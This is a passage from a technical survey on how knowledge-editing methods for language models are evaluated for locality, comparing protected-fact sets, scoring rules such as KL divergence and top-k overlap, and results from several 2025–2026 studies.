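| 50 | Knowledge graph | 99.09 | 64.81 |
| 50 | Similarity | 81.91 | 90.04 |

After one edit, similarity was better than the knowledge graph at identifying the damaged facts. After fifty edits, facts with no similarity link to the edits were damaged slightly more than facts one link away. By then ROME had apparently damaged the model in general, and no kind of distance could predict much.

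Wang and colleagues also report that their similarity method detected 90% of the total effect with 10% of the computation. This is less impressive when an edit damages the model generally, because almost any sample of facts would then give a similar average.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues edited 100 facts with MEMIT and drew a network linking each edited entity to the entities most affected. This network gradually grew more like the similarity network and less like the knowledge graph, but the match was far from complete. Links were spread fairly evenly among the affected entities, whereas both of the other networks had a few heavily connected entities and many with hardly any links. The researchers acknowledge that similarity does not capture all of the damage.

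### Leakage in a model with a separate memory

The clearest relationship between internal similarity and damage comes from a very unusual model. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) built a small transformer that runs the same three layers four times and reads from a separate memory between runs. The memory consists of 128 small networks, or *experts*, and the model learns which of them to use for each question. Niu trained it from scratch on about 40,000 artificial facts, or roughly 312 per expert.

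Niu edits a fact by finding the expert that contributes most to recalling it and changing one row of that expert's weights. The table shows how often these edits changed the model's answers about other facts stored in the same expert. Those facts are grouped by the cosine similarity between their hidden states and the edited fact's hidden state.

| Cosine similarity | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
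| 0.0 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

For randomly chosen facts, about 0.1% of answers changed in one test and 1.5% in another. Most of these facts would have been stored in other experts, whose weights the edit did not change. Similarity therefore predicted damage among facts that shared the edited weights, but the table does not show whether it also does so for facts stored in other weights.

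Changing all 320 rows of the expert instead of one raised the share of changed answers in the same expert from 6–30% to 78–92%, depending on the training run. The larger edit was no more successful at changing the target fact, so nearly all of its additional effect was damage to other facts.

An ordinary language model has no such experts to confine an edit, and Niu does not claim that the results extend to pretrained models. But the experiment shows that leakage can increase steeply with similarity when other conditions are favourable.

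It also shows that a fact can change correctly without being stored near the edit. Niu tested two-step questions, comparable to asking for the country of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. If a model answers by looking up the tower's city and then that city's country, an edit that changes the city to Rome also changes the final answer to Italy, although no stored fact about Italy has changed. On a set of questions shared by all the models, the final answer changed correctly after 86% of successful edits in the model with loops and memory, but after only about 1% in an ordinary transformer of similar depth. The ordinary transformer changed none of the unrelated answers in the test, so on locality alone it would have been the better model to edit.

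### Damage that key overlap does not predict

The leakage formula describes one layer, but an edit also affects the layers after it. *One Mask to Rule Them All* examined whether ROME and MEMIT edits to different facts work through the same weights. It used 3,000 CounterFact edits to train a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, then applied the mask to unseen edits. On GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer again for 82% of the unseen ROME edits.

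They found that the mask works by removing excess attention to the edited subject in later layers. That attention could still cause errors on facts with orthogonal keys when the edited subject appears in the prompt, as in CounterFact+. The mask result also makes it less likely that leaks from successive edits point in random directions and cancel out, since the edits seem to have much in common.

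A large overlap also does not guarantee that a related fact will change correctly. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* measured key overlap between edits and the facts that should change with them, and found that correct propagation did not rise steadily with overlap. Strong overlap helps when both facts need similar changes in the layer's output, but causes conflict when they need different ones. The tower's city and country could easily conflict this way, because one output has to become "Rome" and the other "Italy".

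### The circularity objection

An evaluator could still count a fact as unrelated to an edit if its key hardly overlaps with the edited fact's key. Like a cut-off on text similarity, this definition can misclassify facts in both directions. It would wrongly exclude the tower's height from the unrelated facts, at least when the question begins with the tower's name, and might wrongly include the answer about the tallest structure in Paris.

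It also has a more basic problem, which follows from the leakage formula:

1. An edit shifts another fact by the residual times a factor that depends on the overlap of their keys.
2. The evaluator protects only facts for which this factor is below some limit, say 0.05.
3. Every protected fact therefore shifts by less than 5% of the residual.
4. The test will find little damage at the edited layer, however much the edit disturbs other facts.

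In the worked example, the protected set would contain only the fact with the orthogonal key, which does not move. The test would omit the fact that moved by 0.55r because the edit affected it.

Under this definition, an editor that disturbed 200 facts and one that disturbed 20,000 could both score close to 100%, because the evaluator would exclude the disturbed facts in each case. The number of excluded facts would be more informative than the score.

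The objection does not apply equally to every version of the definition. A small shift at one layer does not guarantee a correct answer, because attention in later layers can still cause damage. If the evaluator selects facts by their keys in the unedited model and then tests an editor that changes other weights, such as LoRA fine-tuning, the formula does not guarantee a good result, so finding little damage would be informative. But the same protected set would be easy for ROME by construction and possibly hard for fine-tuning, so comparing the two on it would be unfair.

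### Using internal similarity to find test facts

One reply to the objection is to use internal similarity, like text similarity, to find facts worth testing rather than to decide which facts should change. The tower's height would then be an excellent test fact, because it has the same key as the edited fact but the edit should not change it.

The evaluator is now more likely to test facts with high overlap instead of excluding them, so the selection no longer guarantees a good score. The evaluator can also include facts with medium and low overlap and check whether damage declines with overlap as the formula predicts. Damage to facts with almost no overlap would suggest that the edit affects them through another mechanism.

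A test made up mostly of high-overlap facts will exaggerate an editor's average damage, so it also needs a random sample of facts. It may also bias comparisons between editors. Facts chosen by key overlap at ROME's layer are the ones ROME is most likely to disturb, while fine-tuning may do its worst damage to other facts. To compare the two fairly, an evaluator could select facts using several measures, such as key overlap, gradient similarity and text embeddings, and test both editors on the combined set.

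## How a change in an unrelated fact is scored

After choosing the protected facts, an evaluator must also decide what counts as a change in one of them. An edited model may reword its old answer, or give the same answer but assign it a much lower probability. Some scoring methods count these changes as damage and others don't, so the same edited model can get very different results on the same protected set.

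### One question, five scores

Suppose an edit has changed a model's answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the protected question is "Where is the Louvre?" The benchmark's answer is "Paris, France", which the tokenizer splits into three tokens: "Paris", the comma and "France". The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the model's reply, as if only five tokens were possible.

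| First token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 60% | 30% |
| The | 20% | 40% |
| In | 10% | 5% |
| France | 5% | 5% |
| Rome | 5% | 20% |

Before the edit, the model replies "Paris, France". Afterwards it replies "The Louvre is in Paris." Evaluators could score this change in five ways.

- *Exact-answer accuracy* requires the model to produce the benchmark's answer token for token. The edited model fails, although its reply is correct.
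- *Token accuracy* feeds the correct answer to the model piece by piece (a technique known as teacher forcing) and checks whether each next token is the model's first choice. The edited model misses "Paris". Once it has been given "Paris", it gets the comma and "France" right, so it scores two out of three.
- The *old-against-new comparison*, CounterFact's rule, asks whether the old answer is still more probable than the edit's new one. If the comma has a probability of 50% after either city, and the right country 90% after that, "Paris, France" gets 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 13.5%, and "Rome, Italy" gets 9%. The model passes.
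- *KL divergence* compares the whole list of probabilities before and after the edit. It is 0.28 here.
- *Top-k overlap* is the share of the k most probable tokens that the two models have in common. With k = 1 it is zero, because "The" has replaced "Paris". With k = 3 it is 67%, because "Rome" has replaced "In".

If p(t) is a token's probability before the edit and p′(t) its probability afterwards, the KL divergence is

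KL = sum over all tokens of p(t) × ln( p(t) / p′(t) )

It is zero when nothing has changed and has no upper limit.

The edited model has one harmless change, a tendency to reply in full sentences, and one harmful change, a fourfold increase in the probability it gives "Rome". Exact-answer accuracy falls only because of the harmless change. Neither change affects the comparison, while both increase KL divergence, which doesn't distinguish between them.

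### Facts the model never knew

Exact-answer accuracy, token accuracy and the comparison all rely on the benchmark's answer. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues checked how often that answer matches an unedited model's. They gave 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then judged whether each reply agreed with the benchmark. About 33% of the replies did, compared with 51% for CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. The table shows how the unedited model scored on each group, in percent.

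| Protected questions | Exact answer | Token accuracy | Old-against-new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, reply agreed with the benchmark | 0.5 | 40.6 | – |
| zsRE, reply disagreed | 0.0 | 37.6 | – |
| CounterFact, reply agreed | 35.7 | – | 97.6 |
| CounterFact, reply disagreed | 0.0 | – | 81.2 |

Even when Llama 3 could answer a zsRE question correctly, it almost never used the benchmark's exact wording. Token accuracy hardly distinguishes the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. Liu and colleagues attribute this to tokens that are easy to guess from the rest of the answer. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are likely whatever the question was. An edit could therefore erase the fact and leave much of the score intact.

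They attribute the 81.2% in the last row to the same kind of bias, but partial knowledge could explain some of it. A model that wrongly places a Turkish company in Istanbul may still give Ankara a higher probability than Glasgow. That is real knowledge, which an edit could damage and the comparison could detect.

### Weakening MEMIT's protection

To see how damage affects the scores, Liu and colleagues varied the setting λ, which controls how heavily MEMIT penalises changes to other facts. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in one batch, with λ at its usual value of 15,000 and at values up to a hundred times higher or lower. The average disturbance to other facts grew more than two thousandfold from the strongest penalty to the weakest in most of the edited layers.

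| Penalty on other changes | Exact answer (%) | Comparison (%) | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap (%) | Top-10 overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 times the usual | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 |
| 10 times | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 |
| Usual | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 |
| One tenth | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
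| One hundredth | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 |

Weakening the penalty by a factor of 10,000 lowered top-1 overlap from 95.4% to 74.1%, but the comparison score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%. Someone who saw only the comparison score might conclude that the penalty hardly matters.

They also measured how well each score puts the six rows in the expected order, using *Kendall's tau*. This is the number of pairs of rows that the score ranks in the expected order, minus the number it ranks the other way round, divided by the total number of pairs (with a correction for ties). A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relationship and −1 a reversed order. The paper gives tau without its sign, which hides whether a score moved in the right direction. The table restores the sign from the published scores, so a positive value means that the locality score falls as the disturbance grows.

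| Score | Llama 3 | GPT-2 XL | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer, zsRE | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.33 |
| Token accuracy, zsRE | −0.60 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| Exact answer, CounterFact | −0.20 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Comparison, CounterFact | 0.87 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Top-1 overlap, both benchmarks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On zsRE, exact-answer accuracy tended to rise as the edits disturbed the models more. Llama 3 matched 0.2% of the answers before editing and 5.2% after editing with the usual penalty. The 2,000 edits probably taught it to reply in zsRE's short format. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suspected that editing gave T5 some extra practice at answering questions.

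The comparison score works better than its critics suggest. It ranked the settings almost perfectly in all three models, and in Qwen2.5 it fell from 85.5% to 68.5% as the penalty weakened. In Llama 3 its range was narrow, which is a problem if the differences between editors are no larger than the sampling error. Liu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether they are.

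### Ten editors on two benchmarks

They then compared ten editors on Llama 3, again with 2,000 edits at once. Five of the editors appear below, with all scores in percent. Efficacy is measured on the CounterFact edits.

| Editor | Efficacy | CounterFact, comparison | CounterFact, top-1 overlap | zsRE, token accuracy | zsRE, top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
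| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 53.1 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 13.8 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT look equally safe by the comparison score, and AlphaEdit looks slightly safer by token accuracy. Top-1 overlap ranks AlphaEdit below MEMIT on both benchmarks. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to AlphaEdit's design, which drops MEMIT's penalty and instead confines changes to directions that should not affect other knowledge, but can find those directions only approximately.

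If an editor's locality is a fairly stable property, two benchmarks should rank the editors similarly on it. Their rankings by efficacy and generalization agreed, with an average tau of 0.93. The average was 0.10 for the old locality scores and 0.82 for KL divergence and top-k overlap. GPT-2 XL (0.11 and 0.62, respectively) and Qwen2.5 (−0.18 and 0.72) showed the same pattern.

Part of the contrast comes from how the figure of 0.10 was calculated. It is the average of two values, one of which, −0.09, relates the comparison score on CounterFact to token accuracy on zsRE, so the scores differ as well as the benchmarks. When the same type of score is used on both benchmarks, the figures are 0.28 for exact answers and 0.97 for top-1 overlap, which is still a large difference.

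Rankings may also differ legitimately, because the two benchmarks test different kinds of unrelated fact and an editor could preserve one kind but damage the other. Kendall's tau also doesn't account for the size of the differences between scores. MEMIT and three related editors have top-1 overlaps between 76.8% and 76.9% on CounterFact, so their order there means very little.

### Sensitive to what?

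The main evidence for the new scores is their agreement with λ, the strength of the penalty, and Liu and colleagues concede that λ does not fully determine locality. The penalty limits how far a layer's output moves, and KL divergence and overlap measure how far the final output moves, so some agreement is to be expected. Checking whether the new scores agree with people's judgments about which answers have got worse would be a harder test.

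The new scores also depend only on the first token after the question. If both models begin their reply with "The", top-1 overlap is 100% even if the original model's reply goes on to place the Louvre in Paris and the edited model's reply places it in Rome. One could instead generate whole replies and have a judge compare their meaning, but this takes more compute and the judge can make mistakes.

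The new scores also count every shift, harmful or not. AdaEdit changed Llama 3's most likely first token on 86% of the zsRE questions, yet token accuracy rose by more than nine points. The edited model may have learned to give the answer immediately instead of starting a sentence, in which case much of the recorded damage was a change of style. WISE, by contrast, kept the top token on 97.7% of the CounterFact prompts but lost six points on the comparison, perhaps because it changed the relative probabilities of less likely tokens, which top-1 overlap doesn't measure.

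The old scores can reveal severe damage. RLEdit's comparison score of 49.2% is about chance level, which clearly signals a problem. On zsRE, however, RLEdit's token accuracy was only two points below the unedited model's, even though it had changed nearly every first token.

A more sensitive score can't correct a badly chosen protected set, and may increase the effect of a mistake in it. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Italy, for example, the protected set shouldn't include the tower's country. If it does, an edited model that raises the probability of Italy from 1% to 40% still passes a comparison of the two countries as long as France stays ahead. KL divergence and top-k overlap may penalise this partial update, even though it is in the right direction.

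### Most changed answers do not become the new answer

The old-against-new comparison is designed to catch one kind of error, where the edit's new answer spreads to other facts. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much of the damage takes this form. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on 3,000 edits, fed it the correct answers to the protected questions, and compared its most likely token at each position with the original model's. This avoids one fault of ordinary token accuracy, because the edited model has to match the original model instead of an answer the original may never have been able to give.

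When fine-tuning included no protection for other outputs, 98% of the protected predictions on CounterFact changed, but only 19 of those 98 percentage points were changes to a token from the edit's new answer. On zsRE, 49% changed, and less than 0.1 percentage points were changes to the new answer. Comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers would also catch some of the other changes, since the new answer can become more likely than the old one without becoming the top prediction. But it would miss a change from Paris to Lyon if Rome, the edit's new answer, remained less likely than both.

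KLOD itself is a fine-tuning method that uses KL divergence in training. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of "Rome" without controlling how the remaining tokens share what is left. KLOD minimises

loss = shortfall on the new answer + 0.6 × KL over the other tokens + 1.2 × KL within the prompt

The shortfall becomes zero once each token of the new answer reaches a probability of 85%, so training stops raising it. The middle term leaves out the new answer and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 100%. If "Paris" was three times as likely as "The" before the edit, it should still be three times as likely afterwards, although both have lost probability to "Rome". A penalty that included "Rome" would work against the edit. When Jeong and colleagues tried such a penalty, without the prompt term, locality was 32.9% instead of 41.3%.

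With all three terms, KLOD kept 44.8% of the protected predictions on CounterFact, compared with 1.9% for ordinary fine-tuning of the same layer. The share of paraphrases for which the model gave the new answer fell from 55.8% to 47.4%. KLOD computes its penalties only on the text of the edits, so the protected questions are a fair test of whether the benefit extends beyond that text.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few ruined answers can dominate an average. But if the other answers barely change, the average can still be low despite the ruined ones. Jeong and colleagues therefore also report medians and high percentiles. For tokens within the prompts, KLOD's 99th percentile was 0.51, well below the median of 2.32 for ordinary fine-tuning.

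### Low divergence beside heavy damage

The choice of protected contexts still matters when the score covers the whole distribution. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) aimed to stop models from reciting memorised passages. Their method, OVE-MA, changes what selected neurons add to the model's internal state so that chosen tokens of the passage become less likely.

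One measure is the KL divergence on 20 random contexts for each edit. A second, called *same-target damage*, uses other contexts in which the correct next token is one that the compared methods targeted. It counts how many of the unedited model's correct predictions become wrong in those contexts. For example, an edit meant to stop a model reciting a passage about Paris might also make "Paris" less likely after unrelated sentences.

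| Model | Method | Same-target damage | KL divergence, random contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 19.3% | 0.0004 |
| OLMo-7B | OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | 53.3% | 0.0023 |
| OLMo-7B | REVS (an earlier method) | 4.1% | 0.0001 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | OVE-MA, up to 5 updates | 4.3% | 0.0024 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | OVE-MA, up to 20 updates | 16.0% | 0.0148 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | REVS | 12.4% | 1.0619 |

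With up to 20 updates, OVE-MA ruined more than half of the same-target predictions in OLMo-7B, while the average divergence on random text stayed close to zero. In Llama 2, REVS did less same-target damage than OVE-MA did with the larger update budget, but its divergence on random contexts was about 70 times as high. The two measures use different contexts and different scoring rules. The choice of contexts probably explains most of the contrast in OLMo-7B, since a KL score would presumably have been much larger on the same-target contexts than on random text.

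### Testing only facts known beforehand

Hakimi and colleagues count only predictions that the unedited model got right, as the RippleEdits and FACTPROP researchers did with their questions. A simple formula shows why this changes the result. Let k be the share of protected facts the model knew, d the share of those that the edit damages, and g the share of unknown facts it happens to answer correctly afterwards. Then

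accuracy after the edit = k(1 − d) + (1 − k)g

Suppose a model gets 33% of the unrelated facts right before an edit, and the edit makes a fifth of the right answers wrong and a tenth of the wrong answers right. Accuracy on all the facts rises slightly, to 0.33 × 0.8 + 0.67 × 0.1, or 33.1%, but accuracy on the facts the model originally got right falls from 100% to 80%.

Filtering probably has the opposite effect on scores that compare the edited model with the original. When a model can't answer a question correctly, it may give several answers almost equal probability, so a slight shift can change its top answer. Including such questions makes an edit look more harmful, although the model has lost no knowledge. The unedited Llama 3 answered fewer questions correctly on zsRE than on CounterFact, which may be one reason MEMIT's top-1 overlap was lower on zsRE, though the edits and questions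 also differed.

The filter has two drawbacks. It keeps the facts a model knows best, which may be the hardest to damage, so the result is weak evidence about facts the model only just knew. It can also let lucky guesses through. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and if it guesses wrong after the edit, the evaluator mistakenly records a forgotten fact. Requiring the right answer to several wordings of the question removes most of these cases.

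As with RippleEdits, the questions that pass the filter differ between models. To compare two models, an evaluator can use only the questions that pass for both.

### An unchanged exam score and worse use of evidence

Even a perfect score for answers would miss the weaker judgment of outside documents that *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* found after editing. The September 2026 study used facts whose subjects appeared in none of the edits. Of 500 candidate facts, it kept the 174 that Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, answered correctly and confidently under three different wordings. Each question came with a short document, and the score was

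M = ln P(competing answer) − ln P(remembered answer)

If a document claims that the Louvre is in London, M = 3 means the model assigns "London" about 20 times the probability of "Paris". Some documents agreed with the model's memory. Others presented the competing answer as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a false claim with an unsupported appeal to authority.

After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of LoRA, the model's MMLU score was unchanged at 62.75%, but the spread of M across plain false claims had shrunk by 36%. The unedited model firmly rejected some false documents and accepted others, while the edited model's responses varied less. The average change in M can fail to show this, because increases for some facts cancel decreases for others. In a pilot run, the average shift was −2.7 and the median −6.1, while the spread fell by more than half.

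A smaller spread isn't harmful in itself, so the study also tested whether the model's confidence still separated its good decisions from its bad ones. A model that answers only when it strongly prefers one answer should make few errors. The study averaged the error rate over every possible cut-off for "strongly". This average rose by 0.107 after the LoRA edits and by 0.005 after random weight changes of the same size. Among the quarter of decisions in which the model was most confident, errors rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

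In a more realistic test, a search system gave the model three documents for each question: one correct, one out of date and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy fell from 59% to 47% after the LoRA edits and to 45% after 1,000 MEMIT edits. Every question in this test came with conflicting documents, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

The MMLU score didn't change, but the test may well have been too small to detect a change of two or three points. All the MMLU scores in the evidence study are multiples of 1/400, which suggests a sample of about 400 of the exam's 14,000 questions. Perplexity also rose from 9.8 to 29.0, so the LoRA edits did harm the model's predictions of ordinary text. General harm doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because random weight changes that raised perplexity to 26.0 and cut MMLU to 37% increased the error measure by only 0.088.

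The size of the effect is also uncertain. In Mistral 7B, applying the same 1,000 edits in three different orders raised the error measure by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149.

The study also found damage that showed up in an exam score but not in locality scores. Three of the five combinations of model and editor tested fell to chance on MMLU, a four-option exam, after 1,000 edits, while every edit still succeeded and the neighbourhood scores looked normal. One of the three, AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5, scored 27.5%. With the same edits in two other orders, it scored 24.5% and 51.75%, so a single run could be quite misleading about how much damage to expect.

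## The same edits scored under different definitions

ROME and fine-tuning rank in opposite orders on CounterFact and FINE-KED, but those benchmarks differ in more than their protected sets. To isolate the effect of the protected set, a researcher has to make the same edits with the same editors and change only the facts used to test the model. Three recent studies come close to doing this.

### UniEdit's categories

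*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 311,142 edits from Wikidata, covering 25 fields from astronomy to sports science. Each edit has one question whose answer should change and one whose answer should stay the same. The benchmark classifies the questions whose answers should stay the same by what the tested fact shares with the edit. Let (s\*, r\*, o\*) be the edited triple, with o\* as the new answer, and let (s, r, o) be the tested one.

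| Category | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | s ∉ {s\*, o\*}, r ≠ r\* | Symbol for gold |
| Subject shared | s = s\*, r ≠ r\* | Height of the Eiffel Tower |
| Relation shared | s ∉ {s\*, o\*}, r = r\* | City of the Louvre |
| Object shared | s = o\*, r ≠ r\* | Country of Rome |
| One-to-many, same subject | s = s\*, r = r\*, o ≠ o\* | The tower's other designers, after an edit that adds one |
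| One-to-many, same object | s ≠ s\*, r = r\*, o = o\* | Other buildings in Rome |

These conditions don't depend on the edited fact's old answer. A relation-shared question for the Rome edit could therefore be about the Sydney Opera House as easily as the Louvre, which probably makes this category easier than CounterFact's neighbourhood facts.

The sampling procedure has five steps.

1. Take a triple from Wikidata as the edit.
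2. Pick at random the edit's subject, its relation, its object or an entity from anywhere in the database.
3. Draw a triple that contains the chosen item, and draw again if it is the edited triple.
4. Extend it into a chain of up to four triples, each sharing an entity with the next.
5. Choose one entity in the chain as the answer, and have a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write the question.

Because of the fourth step, some questions are indirectly related to the edited subject. For example, one edit gives the diameter of a telescope, and its locality question asks for an asteroid discovered at the telescope's observatory complex.

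Each edit has only one locality question, so the results for different categories come from different edits. The random choice in the second step should make the comparison roughly fair on average, except that an edit whose answer is a date or a number can't have an object-shared question.

### The tower's country in UniEdit

Chen and colleagues formally define locality to exclude all questions whose answers the edit should change, but their sampling procedure removes only the edited triple, not facts the edit implies. If the Rome edit were in UniEdit, the tower's country could appear as a subject-shared question, and the model would have to keep answering "France".

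Rewording a question can change the required answer, because the procedure treats any chain that contains the edited triple as a test of change. The chain for "In which country is the city where the Eiffel Tower stands?" runs from the tower to Rome to Italy, so the answer should become Italy. "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" uses only one triple, which was not edited, so the answer should stay France. A model that answered both questions as required would place the tower in France and its city in Italy.

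This conflict should be rarer in the actual benchmark, because its edits are true and the tested facts come from the same database. But Chen and colleagues define locality as agreement with the original model, which may have been wrong about both facts. Suppose a model wrongly places a museum in Lyon, and an edit correctly moves it to Geneva. To match its original answers, the edited model would have to keep placing the museum in France. The unedited Llama 3.1 8B scored only 43.7% on the edited facts, so many of the edits correct a wrong answer. One could estimate how many subject-shared questions have this problem by checking them against RippleEdits' lists of dependent relations.

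The paper's sample outputs show other effects of comparing an edited model with the unedited one. Before editing, GPT-2 XL described the area of the constellation Cepheus as a large, flat plain with a few hills. ROME, GRACE and AlphaEdit left this wrong answer unchanged, as locality requires. Another edit sets PL/Lua's programming paradigm to procedural programming, and its locality question asks for a subclass of structured programming. The unedited model answered "functional programming". After an edit with T-Patcher, which adds trained neurons to the model's last layer, it answered "procedural programming", which matches Wikidata. The edit's answer probably spread to this question, where it happens to be correct.

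### Editor rankings in UniEdit

The table gives UniEdit's overall locality scores in percent. An answer counts as preserved if each of its tokens is among the edited model's five most likely tokens, which is a more lenient rule than FINE-KED's. The last column shows how well the edits carried over to questions whose answers should change.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, locality | GPT-J, locality | Llama 3.1, locality | Llama 3.1, questions that should change |
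|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.7 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 69.0 |
| IKE | 83.4 | 84.3 | 80.8 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 96.8 | 96.4 | 95.1 | 51.4 |
| SERAC | 88.1 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| T-Patcher | 97.3 | 93.2 | 83.3 | 49.8 |
| GRACE | 99.99 | 99.97 | 99.97 | 51.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.7 | 55.1 |

The ranking depends partly on the model even when the protected set stays the same. T-Patcher ranks second of seven on GPT-2 XL and sixth on Llama 3.1.

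Chen and colleagues chart the separate categories without giving exact figures, so it is hard to say precisely where editors change rank. But the averages limit how much the rankings can change. GRACE lost 0.03 points on Llama 3.1, so even if all its errors fell in a category with 5% of the questions, it would still score 99.4% there. It must be at or very near the top in every sizeable category, mainly because, as on CounterFact, it hardly ever applies its edits to other questions. AlphaEdit lost 1.3 points, so it would score at least 93.6% in a category with a fifth of the questions. IKE lost 19 points, which could be spread evenly or concentrated in one or two categories.

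Chen and colleagues found that, across categories, longer chains did not lower locality and in some cases raised it, for example when the question shared the edit's subject. They suggest that a long sentence overlaps less with the edit and is therefore less likely to trigger it. Someone who mixes simple and multi-step questions in one category could therefore underestimate the damage to simple ones. Questions that shared both the edit's object and its relation were harder than those that shared only the object.

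### Related documents, random documents and single facts

An edit can also consist of a passage of text instead of a triple. For example, a passage about Sheffield might teach a model that it is the twin city of Wellington. Studies of such edits had measured locality with MMLU, where editors differ very little. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, therefore gave each edit three test items:

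- a related document, which is a Wikipedia passage that a search model retrieves for the edit
- a random document, which can be any Wikipedia passage outside the 100 closest to the edit
- a structured fact, which is an unrelated question from an existing collection of triples

They rejected passages containing both the edit's entity and its relation, so that the related document would not restate the edit. For the Rome edit, this would remove a passage giving the tower's city but could keep one giving its country.

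Every edit has all three items, so differences between the sets can't come from differences between edits. The table shows the results of 975 edits, made one at a time, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A small embedding model scores the similarity in meaning between the outputs before and after editing, and identical outputs score 100. UnKE and AnyEdit are editors designed for long texts, and AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA.

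| Editor | Related documents | Random documents | Structured facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80.8 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| MEMIT | 82.4 | 81.7 | 81.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 83.8 | 82.9 | 83.7 |
| UnKE | 80.3 | 79.7 | 73.4 |
| AnyEdit | 81.3 | 80.9 | 75.5 |
| AdaLoRA | 78.9 | 78.9 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.4 | 82.2 | 85.8 |

Fine-tuning ranks last on related documents, second on random documents and first on structured facts. With a score that counts shared wording instead of meaning, it ranks sixth, third and second, so its rank is still lowest on related documents and highest on structured facts.

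The reversal did not occur on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, where fine-tuning ranked last on related documents and sixth on the other two sets. The Llama 3 figures are also inconsistent. The three fine-tuning scores average 81.5, but the paper's main table gives 80.4. For a second collection of edits, the average is 77.6 and the table gives 81.1. Xiong and colleagues don't explain these differences, so small gaps between fine-tuning and the other editors mean little.

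The structured facts also differ from the documents in format and length, averaging about 8 words against about 117, so the change in ranking could come from those differences instead of relatedness. Related and random documents have nearly the same length, so comparing them is a better test of relatedness. Across both models and both collections of edits, fine-tuning scored between 4.5 and 7.1 points lower on related documents than on random ones. No other editor had a gap above 3.2 points. Fine-tuning therefore seems to do more damage to knowledge related to the edit than to random knowledge, at least when the edit is a passage of text.

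The editors also rank differently on these sets than on MMLU. In the second collection of edits to Llama 3, AnyEdit lost the most accuracy of the seven editors on MMLU (1.6 points) but had the best average similarity score on the three sets (86.2). Fine-tuning lost the least on MMLU (0.2 points) but came second to last by similarity. The MMLU differences are so small that chance could explain much of this disagreement.

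### One damage criterion on three protected sets

*When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same damage criterion to three protected sets. The edited models were knowledge-graph embedding models, which, unlike language models, take no text as input. Such a model stores a vector for every entity and relation and uses these vectors to score possible triples. Given the query (Marie Curie, occupation, ?), it ranks possible answers.

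Suppose "chemist" is too low on Curie's list and an edit has to bring it into the top ten. Lai and colleagues count damage when another correct answer was in the top ten before the edit but is not afterwards. They look for it in three places:

- *parameter support*: facts that use the edited vector, such as Linus Pauling's occupation, which is also "chemist"
- *same query*: Curie's other occupations, such as "physicist"
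- *same relation*: the occupations of other people

The table shows how many of 300 edits to a model called DistMult damaged at least one fact in each set. Direct promotion changes the vector for "chemist" just enough to bring that answer into the top ten. Regularised promotion does the same but limits how much the scores of other facts with that answer change. Demotion instead changes Curie's vector to lower the scores of wrong answers that rank above "chemist".

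| Editing method | Parameter support | Same query | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | 0 | 243 | 262 |
| Regularised promotion | 21 | 221 | 233 |
| Demotion | 25 | 14 | 11 |

Direct promotion looks harmless by the first count but is the worst of the three methods by the other two. A second model, ComplEx, gave almost the same numbers. The counts differ because promoting "chemist" raises it in other people's lists as well as Curie's. This doesn't harm the fact that Pauling was a chemist, but if "physicist" was tenth on someone's list, "chemist" may push it to eleventh even though the score for "physicist" hasn't changed.

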